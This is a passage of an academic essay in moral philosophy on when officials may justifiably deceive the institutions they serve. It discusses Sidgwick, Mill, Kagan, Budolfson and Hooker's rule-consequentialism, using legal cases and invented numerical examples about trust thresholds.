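Sidgwick started from a common argument that permitted lies would defeat themselves, because once everybody knew that lying was allowed in some circumstances, nobody would believe what people said in them. He gave three answers. First, the loss of belief may be welcome, as when it discourages people from asking questions they have no right to ask. Second, lies can still work when everybody knows they are allowed. Jurors know that a barrister has a duty to make the best of his client's case, and a skilful one may still convince them that he thinks the client innocent. Third, an agent may know that most people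 do not share his principle and have good reason to believe that his act will not spread it. Everybody could then follow the rule "lie only if you are sincerely convinced that the lie will not be widely imitated". The rule limits itself, since nobody could stay convinced once imitation had spread.

Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do in secret "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world", and added that this opinion should itself be kept comparatively secret. The philosopher Bernard Williams condemned the position as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. His phrase suggests an elite that keeps its real principles from the people it rules. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They accept that consequentialism seems to imply that it is sometimes right to do secretly what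 would be wrong to do openly, but think that people can feel disapproval of such implications and still have reason to accept the theory.

Sidgwick thought that genuine exceptions were rare. Most people disapprove of lying because they believe it is wrong for everybody, including themselves. To justify exempting himself, someone who relies on that disapproval to keep lying rare must differ from other people in some way besides not sharing it. Hiding a deception makes others less likely to copy it, but Sidgwick saw that secrecy also prevents them from discouraging it and usually damages the deceiver's habits of truthfulness.

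An agent may keep a deception secret so that it works or so that others do not copy it, and these reasons differ morally. Grüninger needed secrecy for the false dates to work. He could have wished every officer in his position to do the same, so his justification did not depend on Sidgwick's paradox. Another officer might backdate a stranger's form and think this harmless as long as his colleagues do not start doing it too. He needs secrecy to stop the practice from spreading, and he cannot give a good reason why a colleague should not do the same for another stranger.

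He is also relying on a secret he may not be able to keep. If it comes out, his colleagues will learn that he broke the rule and trusted himself to break it while expecting them to obey, which may set a worse example than openly refusing.

### When a court accepts the excuse

Judges have to consider precedent directly, because excusing one person shows everyone else what the court will excuse. In *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1971, homeless people had moved into empty houses belonging to a London council and argued that necessity justified it. The judges sympathised and acknowledged that the homeless people had entered in an orderly way, but ordered them to leave within 28 days.

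Lord Denning rejected the defence of necessity mainly because of what would follow from accepting it. "Necessity would open a door which no man could shut", he said, and people would come who imagined or invented a need. His colleague Edmund Davies warned that necessity could become a "mask for anarchy". Yet Denning accepted an old case in which passengers on a ferry to London had thrown another man's casket overboard to save 47 people in a storm. Few people can claim to be in a sinking boat, and witnesses can usually confirm it. But homelessness was widespread and lasting, and Denning expected many to claim it falsely.

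In *Commonwealth v. Hutchins* (1991), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts made the weighing explicit. Joseph Hutchins had scleroderma, a chronic disease that builds up scar tissue through the body, and it had narrowed his oesophagus so badly that eating and drinking were painful. He grew and used marijuana, which he had tried without success to get legally. Two of his doctors said it appeared to relieve his symptoms, though a third saw no effect. The trial judge refused to hear evidence of medical necessity and convicted him.

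Massachusetts courts usually asked whether a defendant had faced a clear and imminent danger, could reasonably expect his act to avert it, and had no effective legal alternative. They also asked whether the legislature had already ruled out necessity as an excuse. Before these questions, the majority in Hutchins compared the harm of obeying the law with the harm that "could result from the court's acceptance of necessity as an excuse". They held that relief for Hutchins did not clearly and significantly outweigh the possible damage to the enforcement of drug laws.

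They contrasted him with two other defendants whom the law might excuse. One was a prisoner who escapes because his life is in danger and promptly reports to the authorities. The other was a man who wrests a gun from an attacker and takes it straight to the police. In both cases the excuse would apply to few people, and the authorities would soon know everything.

Chief Justice Paul Liacos, dissenting with one colleague, called the majority's estimate "speculative judicial fact finding". He was confident that juries could tell patients from people who merely wanted the drug, and thought the effect on law enforcement would be negligible, though neither side had figures.

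Under the majority's reasoning, a court would find it hard to excuse an official who falsified records, because the official has hidden the truth from the authorities, while the escaped prisoner has gone to them. But an officer who confessed to the false dates as soon as the refugees were safe would resemble the prisoner much more than one who kept quiet for years would. Confession would also let the institution correct its files, which would limit the harm to reliance.

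The Massachusetts judges weighed the harm that would have come from a ruling for Hutchins, not from the plants he grew. An agent who decides to deceive is not issuing a ruling, so he should not count the harm of a general permission. He should count the smaller effect that his example may have on people who hear of it. A judge may even be right to refuse to excuse an agent who did nothing wrong. Sidgwick noted that people commonly think rebellion is sometimes morally necessary, and also think that governments should always resist it and punish the leaders, because otherwise people would rebel without enough cause. A court could convict a justified deceiver for the same reason, though this would impose a heavy burden on him to discourage others.

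Legislatures can also grant exceptions. Massachusetts later passed a medical marijuana act that expressly permits registered patients to grow a limited amount of the drug. The *Model jury instructions regarding unlawful cultivation with medical marijuana hardship cultivation registration* (2018) describe one registration that allowed up to ten ounces every sixty days. Legislators could require registration and set a limit that officials could check, whereas the judges in 1991 had to accept or refuse a patient's excuse after he had already broken the law.

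## How much of the harm one deception causes

The Massachusetts judges had to ask what would follow if everyone could use Hutchins's excuse. An officer deciding whether to falsify one form controls only that form, and the records will be almost exactly as reliable whichever way he decides. He may conclude that he can leave harm to people's reliance on the records out of his judgment. But every other officer can reason the same way, and if they all falsified records whenever they felt sorry for someone, nobody could use the records.

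The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, calls this a collective action problem. One of his examples is a village that lives off a small lake. Taking one extra fish doesn't affect whether the stock can replenish itself, but if several dozen villagers each take one, the fish die out and everyone suffers. Kagan thinks such cases are especially awkward for act-consequentialists, who are often accused of ignoring rights and promises. Here they seem unable to condemn an act even though the only thing wrong with it is its results.

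### Mill's claim about every lie

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argued that every lie damages trust. Even an unintentional departure from the truth, he wrote, "does that much towards weakening the trustworthiness of human assertion". He thought that people's inability to rely on one another's word held back civilization and happiness more than anything else, so someone who lies for convenience "acts the part of one of their worst enemies". Mill still allowed exceptions, mainly for withholding a fact from a criminal, or bad news from someone dangerously ill, when this would save a person from great and undeserved harm and could be done only by denial.

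Alasdair MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, sets out Mill's argument in three premises:

1. Lying always weakens trustworthiness to some extent.
2. Present well-being, civilization and human happiness in general depend on trustworthiness.
3. Right action is action that promotes the general happiness.

Mill concludes that lying is almost always wrong. That follows only if the damage a lie does to trust outweighs whatever good the lie does, and Mill gives no reason to think it does. He says that the liar "does what depends on him" to damage people's reliance on one another, but that would be true even if his lie did almost no damage.

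The philosopher Harry Frankfurt questioned the premise that happiness depends on trustworthiness. In a 1991 address quoted by MacIntyre, he said that the quantity of lying is enormous "and yet social life goes on". He thought people can still benefit from the company of liars and only have to be careful. MacIntyre agrees that society survives far more lying than Mill would have tolerated. He cites the psychologist Bella DePaulo, whose subjects recorded about two lies a day in diaries. MacIntyre says Mill was wrong if he meant only that lying tears the social fabric.

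MacIntyre thinks Mill meant something narrower by "civilization". Mill believed that lying was endemic among peoples he called savages, and among the uneducated and subjected everywhere, and he called it "a vice of slaves". These are prejudices of his time and class, but they show that he knew societies could get by with a great deal of lying. By a civilized society he meant one whose members use public argument to work out how to live, and become better judges by taking part. On MacIntyre's reading, lying harms such a society as false data harm a science. Truthfulness is part of what its members are trying to achieve as well as a means to it.

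This reading defends Mill against Frankfurt. It also suits institutions fairly well, because a police file is more like a laboratory notebook than like small talk. But it does not show how much harm one lie does, since sciences survive individual frauds just as societies survive individual liars. MacIntyre concludes that people engaged in a common inquiry must be truthful without exception, and he acknowledges that this conflicts with the exceptions Mill allows. Someone who accepts MacIntyre's rule no longer weighs the effects of a single lie, and so does not need an estimate of them.

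### Harrod's million lies

In *Utilitarianism revised* (1936), the economist Roy Harrod argued that adding up the effects of separate lies understates what they do together. In the central passage, which Frey quotes in *On Causal Consequences*, Harrod says that the effects of some acts grow faster than their number, so that doing such an act *n* times in similar circumstances has more than *n* times the effect of doing it once. For example, a million lies told within certain limits of time and space may destroy much more than a million times as much confidence as any one of them.

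This is plausible, because someone who catches one colleague in a lie can go on believing the rest, whereas someone who catches half of them can't rely on any. But Harrod's point makes a single lie harder to judge. Suppose that one lie told in an otherwise honest society does 1 unit of harm, a million lies do 10 million, and each liar gains 5. Each person who compares that gain with the harm of a single lie will decide to lie. Together they gain 5 million and do 10 million units of harm. None of their calculations includes the extra 9 million units of harm, although each is correct for a lie told alone.

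They are mistaken, though, because none of them is lying alone. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, writing about people who cheat on their use of gas when supply is under strain, pointed out that the total harm is the sum of what each cheat adds to the harm done by earlier cheats. If the total is a calamity, some of those additions must be harmful. The same sum applies to Harrod's lies. If the first lie does 1 unit of harm and the average is 10, many later ones must do more than 10. If the harm per lie rises steadily, the last lie does 19. Someone who gains 5 units by lying should therefore not lie once about 222,000 other people have, because after that the next lie does more than 5 units of harm.

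An agent therefore has to ask how much harm his deception adds to that of all the others, including those he has not heard about. He can't work this out from Harrod's observation. Trust may also hold for a long time and then break, instead of wearing away steadily. In that case, nearly every deception adds no harm and one adds a great deal.

### A small chance of a large loss

Kagan answers that a deceiver who cannot tell whether his act is the one that matters should count the chance that it is. His example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each time the butcher has sold 25 chickens he orders another crate, and 25 more birds suffer on a factory farm. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so on average buying one chicken causes one more chicken to suffer.

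Strictly, the butcher's order depends on the total sold that day, not on a customer's place in the queue. If the shop sells 67 chickens, he orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one customer had stayed at home. If it sells exactly 50, any one of the 50 customers could have prevented the second crate by staying at home. The customer doesn't know which kind of day it is, so the average effect of a purchase stays the same.

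In general terms, suppose that *n* people perform some act, that together they do good worth *g* and harm worth *B*, and that one of the acts triggers all the harm. Each person does a certain good of *g*/*n* and has a 1/*n* chance of triggering *B*:

expected harm of one act = (1/*n*) × *B* = *B*/*n*

If the practice does more harm than good, *B* is larger than *g*, so *B*/*n* is larger than *g*/*n*. Each person should therefore refrain, and no one has to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Kagan credits the philosopher Derek Parfit with inspiring his whole discussion. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit reasoned similarly about voting. One vote hardly ever decides an election, but when it does, it affects everyone the government rules.

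Kagan rejects reaching the figure *B*/*n* by simply dividing the blame. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If each is "responsible" for five lives, the fifth did better by joining in than by saving one other person whom nobody else could reach. That is clearly wrong, because the fifth made no difference to the 25. Similarly, dividing the organs lost after the German transplant scandal by the number of dishonest doctors would not show what any one doctor's falsified record had changed.

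Some philosophers doubt that there has to be a trigger, because each deception might lower trust by an amount too small for anyone to notice. Kagan argues that there could not be a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current too slightly for the victim to feel the change. If someone asks the victim after each switch whether he is in pain, he says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change at some switch.

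The argument applies well to institutions because people's reliance shows in what they do. An official who at first acts on every report unchecked, but checks them all after the thousandth exposure, must have changed his practice at one or more points along the way. The care-home director changes hers when she crosses her threshold. Trust may also fade gradually, with officials asking for one more document after each exposure. If so, each exposure causes a small, definite harm that the agent can count directly.

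### When an institution has slack

Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts that some acts trigger large harms but denies that the chance is anything like 1/*n*. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbor to burn. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning would suggest that each purchase leads to about one more T-shirt. But a customer who knows how the business works can be nearly certain that sales will not exceed 18,000, and so that his purchase will have no effect.

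Budolfson uses "slack" or "buffer" to mean the gap between usual sales and the trigger. Its reliability matters most, and it can be modest in size. He compares it to an election in which one candidate has a dependable lead. Even if the lead is not huge, a single vote for the other candidate has almost no chance of deciding the result.

Institutions can also tolerate some deception. The care-home director had a long record to go on and kept relying on reports after another deception was exposed. Most large organizations expect a few dishonest employees and plan for them. An officer in such an organization might know that one more exposed falsehood will lead only to a reprimand.

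Kagan had already conceded much of this. He imagines that a reliable informant tells a customer exactly how many chickens the shop will sell that day, and that the number is nowhere near a multiple of 25. The purchase then does no expected harm, and the consequentialist has no objection to it, setting aside its effect in encouraging others. So Kagan and Budolfson largely agree about what a fully informed person should do, but they disagree about how much people usually know. Kagan thinks that people normally don't know their position, while Budolfson thinks that anyone who looks into a real supply chain will find good evidence of buffers. Alastair Norcross, another defender of the expected-value answer, has argued that critics who appeal to more complex causal mechanisms have not undermined his calculations or Kagan's.

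According to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Julia Nefsky doubts that expected value can explain why individuals should act, because each either has a tiny chance of making a difference or can make only a tiny difference. But if a thousand agents each ignored a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm, one of them would cause it. A small chance of harm is therefore a good reason to give the harm little weight, but not to ignore it.

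A companion post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), has a better reply to Budolfson. It argues that the strongest reasons for thinking one person's act makes no difference are usually also reasons for thinking the group's acts make none. If an institution can absorb hundreds more exposures, then dozens of officers who each falsify a form will not together ruin it. An officer who appeals to this slack is then not exploiting anyone. He goes wrong only if too many others are using up the same slack without his knowledge.

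### An invented breaking point

Suppose an office that handles traffic fines lets its officers cancel them on their own word. The managers will withdraw this power for good once a certain number of false cancellations have come to light. Nobody knows that number, but it is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. Count the harm of one undeserved fine as one unit. Withdrawing the power then does 10,000 units of harm if 10,000 drivers have to pay undeserved fines that an officer would have cancelled.

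One more exposure matters only if it is the one that reaches the breaking point. With 40 other exposures, for example, the breaking point would have to be 41. The chance that an additional exposure reaches the breaking point is 1 in 1,000 for any number of other exposures up to 999. An exposure therefore does 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 units of harm on average. All 1,000 together do 10,000 units, which is the full harm, as Gibbard's sum requires.

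A deception does this harm of 10 units only if somebody discovers it. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units. An officer who backdates a form to spare a stranger an undeserved fine gains 1 unit for the stranger, so the expected harm to reliance offsets half the benefit. If the chance of exposure were 10 per cent, it would offset all of the benefit. At 20 per cent, the expected harm would be 2 units, and the deception would be disproportionate. Sissela Bok warns that liars tend to underrate the chance of exposure, so an officer's estimate of 5 per cent may be too low.

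The results change sharply when the officer knows more about where the office stands.

| What the officer knows | Chance that one more exposure ends reliance | Expected harm of an exposure | Expected harm of a deception with a 5% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking point anywhere from 1 to 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 |
| The same, but reliance has survived 500 exposures | 1 in 500 | 20 | 1 |
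| The same, but reliance has survived 900 exposures | 1 in 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Breaking point above 500, and total exposures sure to stay below 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliance has already ended for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The office depends on one informant, and one exposure ends reliance | Certain | 10,000 | 500 |

If an office is known to be well short of the number of exposures that would break trust in it, one more deception does no harm to that trust, as Budolfson would expect. If there have been 40 exposures and the breaking point is above 500, the office can absorb another 460, which would take about 9,200 deceptions if each had a 5 per cent chance of exposure. But officers seldom know this much. They hear about only some exposures, and an officer relying on last year's figures may not know that his colleagues have since used up the remaining margin.

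In the two rows where reliance has survived many exposures, the harm is higher only because the example fixes a limit of 1,000, so each harmless exposure brings the breaking point closer. If the limit is unknown, surviving 900 exposures could instead suggest that the office is sturdy. Suppose someone thinks the limit is equally likely to be 100 or 100,000. Before any exposures, the expected harm of the next one is 100 units if the limit is 100 and 0.1 if it is 100,000, or about 50 on average. After 500 harmless exposures he can rule out the limit of 100, and the expected harm of another falls to about 0.1. An agent with no track record to go on should therefore worry mostly about the possibility that the institution is fragile, even if he thinks it is no more likely to be fragile than sturdy.

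Rudolf Mösenbacher, in *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?* ("Can Consequentialists Deal with Overdetermination?"), distinguishes periodic thresholds from singular ones. The butcher's order is periodic, since he places another after every 25 sales. The collapse in the fines office is singular, so once it has happened, each further deception does no more harm. This has the perverse result that the officers of a thoroughly dishonest department could make each new lie harmless by having already told so many. Similarly, Budolfson observes that factory farmers could undermine the utilitarian case against buying their meat by adding so much waste to the supply chain that no customer made a difference.

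Reliance is seldom lost for good, though. Managers who have withdrawn a power may restore it after a few honest years, but the exposure of another deception could stop them. An officer in a distrusted department should therefore count the chance that his deception will hold back a recovery, as the lie did in the trust experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues. This harm can be large if a recovery is under way. The false entry may also cause separate harm if nobody checks it.

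The row with one informant gives 500 units for a single deception, a thousand times the figure at the top of the table. That comparison is a little unfair, since one person's information will usually be worth less than a whole department's. If it were worth 200 units, the expected harm of a deception with a 5 per cent chance of exposure would be 10, still 20 times the figure at the top of the table. A sole informant may also be less likely to be exposed, because nobody else is reporting on the same facts, but then the institution will act on the falsehood for longer.

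### Whose share is large

A junior officer in a large organization who falsifies one minor record causes a negligible share of the harm to trust if colleagues' reports would let the organization notice a serious error and it has withstood the exposure of similar deceptions before. He still has to consider the person he deceives, the example he sets and whether he is being fair to honest colleagues, but in such a case damage to trust gives him hardly any reason to tell the truth.

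One deception can cause great harm when the institution cannot check or replace the agent's word, as with a sole informant, a laboratory's only analyst, or an official who reports for many others. Paul Grüninger commanded the force whose records Bern used to learn who had entered St Gallen and when, so an exposure could cast doubt on the whole canton's figures. A constable who altered one card would have risked much less harm. Grüninger also repeated the deception until he was likely to be caught, and he cannot have supposed that Bern's trust could withstand much deception, since officials there already had conflicting reports from the border.

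One agent among many can also cause a large share of the harm if the institution is near its breaking point. Kagan imagines a light above the butcher's counter that flashes yellow when the next purchase will trigger an order. Institutions don't have such a light, but an agent can look for signs such as a recent scandal, a new inspector or superiors who have started to query routine reports. An officer who was right in March to think his deception harmless may be wrong in June, after a colleague has been exposed.

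The German and Pakistani scandals suggest that a breaking point can come very early, after exposures at a handful of clinics or of a single vaccination campaign. Both deceptions involved something people already feared, and both occurred in services that depend on the cooperation of strangers, who could withdraw it without immediate harm to themselves. An agent in such a service should not assume that his institution can withstand hundreds of exposures.

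## The rule-consequentialist argument

An officer who is considering whether to backdate a stranger's form rarely knows how close his institution is to losing confidence in its staff, so he can't tell how much harm his deception would add. Rule-consequentialists don't need that estimate, because they judge his act by the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. On this view, if a rule that let officers backdate forms out of kindness would do more harm than good, he acts wrongly, even if his own deception would not have affected anyone's trust.

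George Berkeley held a view of this kind in 1712, that the public good should guide people when they frame moral laws, and that they should then simply obey those laws. Harrod's point about a million lies belongs to the same tradition. Brad Hooker has developed the best-known current version. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he holds that the right code is the one that would have the highest expected value if "the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere in each new generation" internalised it. People internalise a rule when it shapes what they are disposed to do, which takes more than memorising it. An act is wrong if the right code forbids it. Hooker measures value by well-being, with some priority for the worst off.

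### Choosing a code

In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker (2020) starts by agreeing with act-consequentialists that people should not make everyday decisions by calculating the consequences of every option. He argues that people often don't know all their options, what each would lead to, or how likely that is. Finding out can be more trouble than the decision is worth, as when someone walks to work for months while he researches which of two cheap bicycles to buy. People also miscalculate, often in their own favour. Hooker finds it striking that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also benefit the country. If everybody knew that others would lie, steal or break promises whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, people would put much of their effort into protecting themselves and would hardly trust what anyone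 said.

Act-consequentialists therefore usually recommend making decisions by familiar rules, such as "Don't lie", but they still hold that a particular lie is right if it does the most good. Hooker illustrates the difference with an employee whose boss asks whether he left work early yesterday. Because she and his colleagues were all elsewhere, he is very confident that a lie would succeed, and he is nearly certain that the truth would annoy her and cause tension. If his estimates are sound, an act-consequentialist has to say that lying is right, while also advising him to follow a rule that forbids it. Hooker says that lying is wrong because the best code forbids it. He finds it very counterintuitive to tell people how to decide and then condemn the decisions they reach that way.

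Rule-consequentialists choose a code by adding up its costs and benefits. Many of these come from people obeying the rules, but some come just from people accepting them. For example, office staff who all know that their colleagues won't lie to them can plan further ahead. Teaching costs count too. In Hooker's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), a complicated and demanding code would be worth 5 units more than a simple one once people had accepted it. But teaching the demanding code costs 7 units and teaching the simple one costs 1, so the simple code comes out ahead by 1 unit.

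He counts only the burden of teaching people who have not yet learned another morality. Otherwise, the difficulty of unlearning a society's prejudices would count against reforming them. By the same reasoning, police officers who habitually cover for each other can't argue that honesty is a bad rule for them because they would struggle to learn it.

Hooker also assumes that some people will never accept the code, and suggests setting acceptance at about 90 per cent. A code designed for perfect obedience would not need rules about punishment. Similarly, a code for officials needs inspections and penalties as well as a rule about honesty, because some officials will lie anyway.

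Finally, he judges codes by their expected value, since it would be unfair to blame people for not knowing which rules will turn out best. If two codes have the same expected value, he chooses the one closer to existing morality, because large social changes tend to have unexpected effects, most of which seem to be bad.

### Three rules for agents

Hooker thinks the best code would forbid physical attacks, theft, promise-breaking and lying, and would require people to do some good for others. It would also include an overriding rule to prevent disasters, even by breaking the other rules. Three simple rules for an institution's agents show why he includes it:

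- **The ban:** never deceive your institution.
- **The benefit rule:** deceive it when you judge that the benefit is greater than the harm.
- **The disaster rule:** deceive it only to prevent a disaster.

Suppose that 100 agents in similar institutions each come to believe that a deception would do more good than harm. Sixty of them are right. Nine of these would each do 50 units of good by preventing a disaster, such as a death. The other 51 would do about 3 units of good each, or 150 in total, by sparing people things like undeserved fines. The remaining 40 are wrong, perhaps because they have misunderstood the facts or missed an honest solution, and each would do a net harm of 12 units.

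Under the benefit rule, all 100 agents deceive. Superiors know that their staff follow this rule, so they check more reports, withdraw discretion and ignore some true warnings. Suppose this does 300 units of harm. Under the disaster rule, only the ten agents who believe they face a disaster deceive, and nine of them are right. Superiors lose less trust, which does 40 units of harm. The ban scores 0 because it is the baseline for the other rules.

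| | Ban | Benefit rule | Disaster rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who deceive | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Gains from correct judgments | 0 | +600 | +450 |
| Losses from mistakes | 0 | −480 | −12 |
| Cost of lost trust | 0 | −300 | −40 |
| **Total** | **0** | **−180** | **+398** |

Agents who follow the benefit rule are right more often than not, and before counting lost trust they gain a net 120 units. But three-quarters of the 600 units they gain from correct judgments come from the nine disasters. In the other cases a mistake loses about four times as much as a correct judgment gains, so agents would have to be right about four times in five to break even. They are right in only 51 of the 90 cases that the disaster rule excludes. Those 90 deceptions lose 318 units in total, even if nobody's trust suffers.

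The ban protects trust completely but lets nine disasters happen. It beats the disaster rule only if the disaster rule would lose more than 438 units of trust, which is the 450 gained by preventing the nine disasters minus the 12 lost by the one mistake. That is about eleven times the assumed loss of 40 and well above the 300 lost under the benefit rule, which allows ten times as many deceptions. Agents might find the disaster rule harder to learn than a ban, and any extra burden of teaching it would count towards the 438.

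These numbers are invented, but the conclusion depends mainly on their pattern. The disaster rule does well if a few deceptions do a great deal of good in cases agents can recognise, while the rest do little good and agents often misjudge them. Paul Grüninger's deception almost certainly belongs to the first group. The officer's deception with the backdated form belongs to the second, so the disaster rule forbids it even if he has judged it correctly.

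### Whether faultless agents could trust each other

Under the benefit rule, mistakes do more damage than lost trust. D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that even people who made no mistakes would do badly if they judged each act by its consequences. He was writing about act-utilitarianism, the kind of act-consequentialism that counts only well-being. An ethics handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, *Singer, "Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?"*, sets out Hodgson's argument step by step.

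Suppose the care-home inspector and the director he reports to both always do whatever has the best consequences, never miscalculate, and know this about each other. The inspector will report truthfully only if doing so does the most good, and it does good only if the director believes him. She will believe him only if she thinks he has a reason to tell the truth, but his only reason is that he expects her to believe him. Neither can form an expectation without first knowing the other's, so she learns nothing from his reports. A society of such people would lose the benefits of communication without anyone behaving badly.

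The philosopher Peter Singer replied that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so telling the truth is more likely to help, even if the listener has only a 50% chance of believing it. The handout includes the objection that some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether there is a late train on Monday evenings. An inspector's report on whether a home is safe answers a question of this kind.

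Singer also argued that the value of truth-telling as a practice gives each person a reason to support it by telling the truth. Hodgson had anticipated this argument, saying that people who formed a habit of telling the truth, and kept to it when a lie would do more good, would have partly given up act-utilitarianism. The handout adds that the reason to support the practice would be weak anyway, since one lie hardly damages the practice.

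David Lewis replied more briefly in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he thought Hodgson had tacitly assumed that his utilitarians knew nothing except what he had put into the example. If the inspector and the director may draw on other knowledge, the circle is easier to break. They might know, for example, that inspectors' reports have nearly always been true. The director then has a reason to believe the next one, and so the inspector has a reason to make it true. Lewis was not defending his own view, and Nolan's *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021) quotes him as saying that consequentialism is "all wrong as everyday ethics".

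This explains how people who already expect the truth could keep telling it, but not how they came to expect it. Adrian Piper argues in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* that there is no consistent way to describe an ideal society of act-utilitarians who all know one another's principles. That may be a serious problem for act-utilitarianism as a theory of the good society, but it matters less to a police force or a hospital, which has years of records showing how often its staff tell the truth.

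Existing institutions are therefore unlikely to suffer the complete breakdown that Hodgson described. Inspectors who hide one fault in ten still tell the director a good deal, as the earlier example showed. If Lewis is right, the benefit rule reduces trust, and only evidence can show whether the loss is nearer 30 units or 300.

An officer who follows the benefit rule also could not treat himself as the only exception. In *Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation*, Piper quotes Sidgwick's remark that an enlightened utilitarian would have no reason to think that others in his position would act differently.

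### Sticking to a rule when breaking it would do more good

Critics have accused rule-consequentialists of "rule worship", meaning that they would obey a rule even when this would obviously lead to disaster. The disaster rule is a reply to this objection. In Hooker's example, someone can reach a nuclear power plant in time to prevent an accident only by taking another person's car without permission, and the best code requires him to take it.

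The objection is harder to answer when the gain is small. Suppose the officer is right that backdating the form would do slightly more good than harm, even after counting lost trust. If the rules exist only to produce good consequences, it seems incoherent to forbid the act with the best ones.

Hooker answers that rule-consequentialists need not make doing the most good their overriding aim. A rule-consequentialist's basic motive could be to act in ways she can defend impartially to everyone, and she may think following impartially justified rules is the best way to do so. Hooker argues for the theory on the grounds that it explains people's firmest moral convictions better than its rivals do and justifies those convictions impartially, so his defense doesn't start from the goal of good consequences either.

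This reply works, but it is less useful to someone who reached the theory by weighing harms. A person who cares about damage to trust only because it hurts people has no obvious reason to follow a rule when following it hurts people more. To accept the rule even then, he has to care about something else, such as acting on principles that others could share. If he doesn't, he can still use the disaster rule as a practical guide because he will probably misjudge the smaller cases, but he would then be an act-consequentialist.

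David Lyons raised a different difficulty in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), arguing that simple kinds of rule-utilitarianism recommend exactly the same acts as act-utilitarianism. If the rule is "Never backdate a form", and an officer finds a case where backdating would do more good, a better rule would seem to be "Never backdate a form, except in cases like this one". The same reasoning applies to each further exception. Once the rule contains every useful exception, it permits whatever an act-consequentialist would permit, so it serves no purpose.

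Hooker's theory does not collapse into act-consequentialism because he compares the effects of people internalising rules, which differ from the effects of perfect obedience. A rule with dozens of exceptions is hard to teach. It also gives people many chances to persuade themselves that an exception applies when it merely suits them, and others know this and rely on them less. At some point, adding another exception does more harm than good. A rule whose only exception is for preventing disaster will therefore sometimes forbid a useful lie that act-consequentialism would allow.

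However, the reply supports limiting the number of exceptions without showing that there should be only one. Institutions train their staff for years and can teach them more complicated rules than parents can teach children. A hospital might add a narrow second exception that its doctors apply correctly and its managers know about. Whether the exception is worth having depends on how often doctors would apply it too broadly.

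### Rules for a world unlike ours

Rule-consequentialists choose rules by imagining that most people accept them, but a person has to act among others who may not. Suppose a government funds hospitals according to the need they report, and every hospital but one exaggerates. If nearly all managers were honest, the honest manager's report would bring her patients their fair share, but as things are, her honesty costs them funding and seems to achieve nothing.

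Lyons thought it unfair for a moral theory to demand such sacrifices. Hooker reports a newer version of the objection from Douglas Portmore, who argues that a person has no sufficient reason to follow a burdensome rule if doing so does no good and leads no one else to follow it. Derek Parfit replied that rule-consequentialists should look for rules that would work best at different levels of acceptance. One of these would tell people not to make sacrifices that "would do no good whatever".

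Parfit's rule helps the honest manager less than it may seem to. Her accurate report probably does some good, because an auditor could compare it with the others and discover the exaggeration. Her patients, rather than she, would also bear the sacrifice. The disaster rule would permit her to exaggerate if patients would die without the money and she had no honest way to get it. If they would only wait longer for minor treatment, she would have to report the truth and complain about the other hospitals.

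Imagining a world where most people behave well is especially misleading as a guide to deceiving an authority. If nine in ten Swiss people had accepted the best code in 1938, the government would probably not have closed the border to people in danger, and nobody would have needed a rule about falsifying entry dates. A code for actual officers needs rules for what to do when their superiors reject it. Hooker's allowance for a minority who don't accept the code makes room for such rules, although he introduced it mainly to explain punishment. Some rule-consequentialists instead compare the effects of teaching a code to everyone, and expect people to learn it unevenly. This makes it easier to account for senior officials who have learned it badly.

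### How bad a disaster has to be

The disaster rule depends on what counts as a disaster, and Hooker does not set a single threshold. Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, quotes him as saying that a small disaster can justify breaking a small promise, while stealing requires a larger one and seriously injuring an innocent person a much larger one. The more serious a deception is, then, the greater the harm it should have to prevent. Saving one person from injury might justify a misleading answer about where he is, but not falsifying a laboratory's results on a drug that thousands of people take.

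Leonard Kahn tests the idea with a story in which a demon will torture 8 million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should clearly lie. He should also lie to save 7,999,999 people, and the same reasoning continues as the number falls. If the number eventually becomes too small to count as a disaster, it seems arbitrary that one more victim should determine whether the lie is wrong.

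In *Rule consequentialism and disasters*, Kahn argues that every plausible ethical theory needs something like a disaster clause, so any vagueness in the term "disaster" would be no reason to prefer another theory. He also denies that the term is vague. He defines a situation as a disaster if allowing everyone to break the rule to prevent it would have better consequences than not allowing them to.

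Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, disagrees with Kahn about the vagueness. She says his example is poor, because saving a single Londoner from a year of torture would surely justify an ordinary lie, but the puzzle returns if John has to cut off Harriet's finger instead. She argues that the best code would not contain an exact number, because people would find it hard to internalise a rule that attached great importance to a tiny difference. In some hard cases, breaking the rule will be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. It may then be inappropriate to blame people, though they should perhaps feel some regret.

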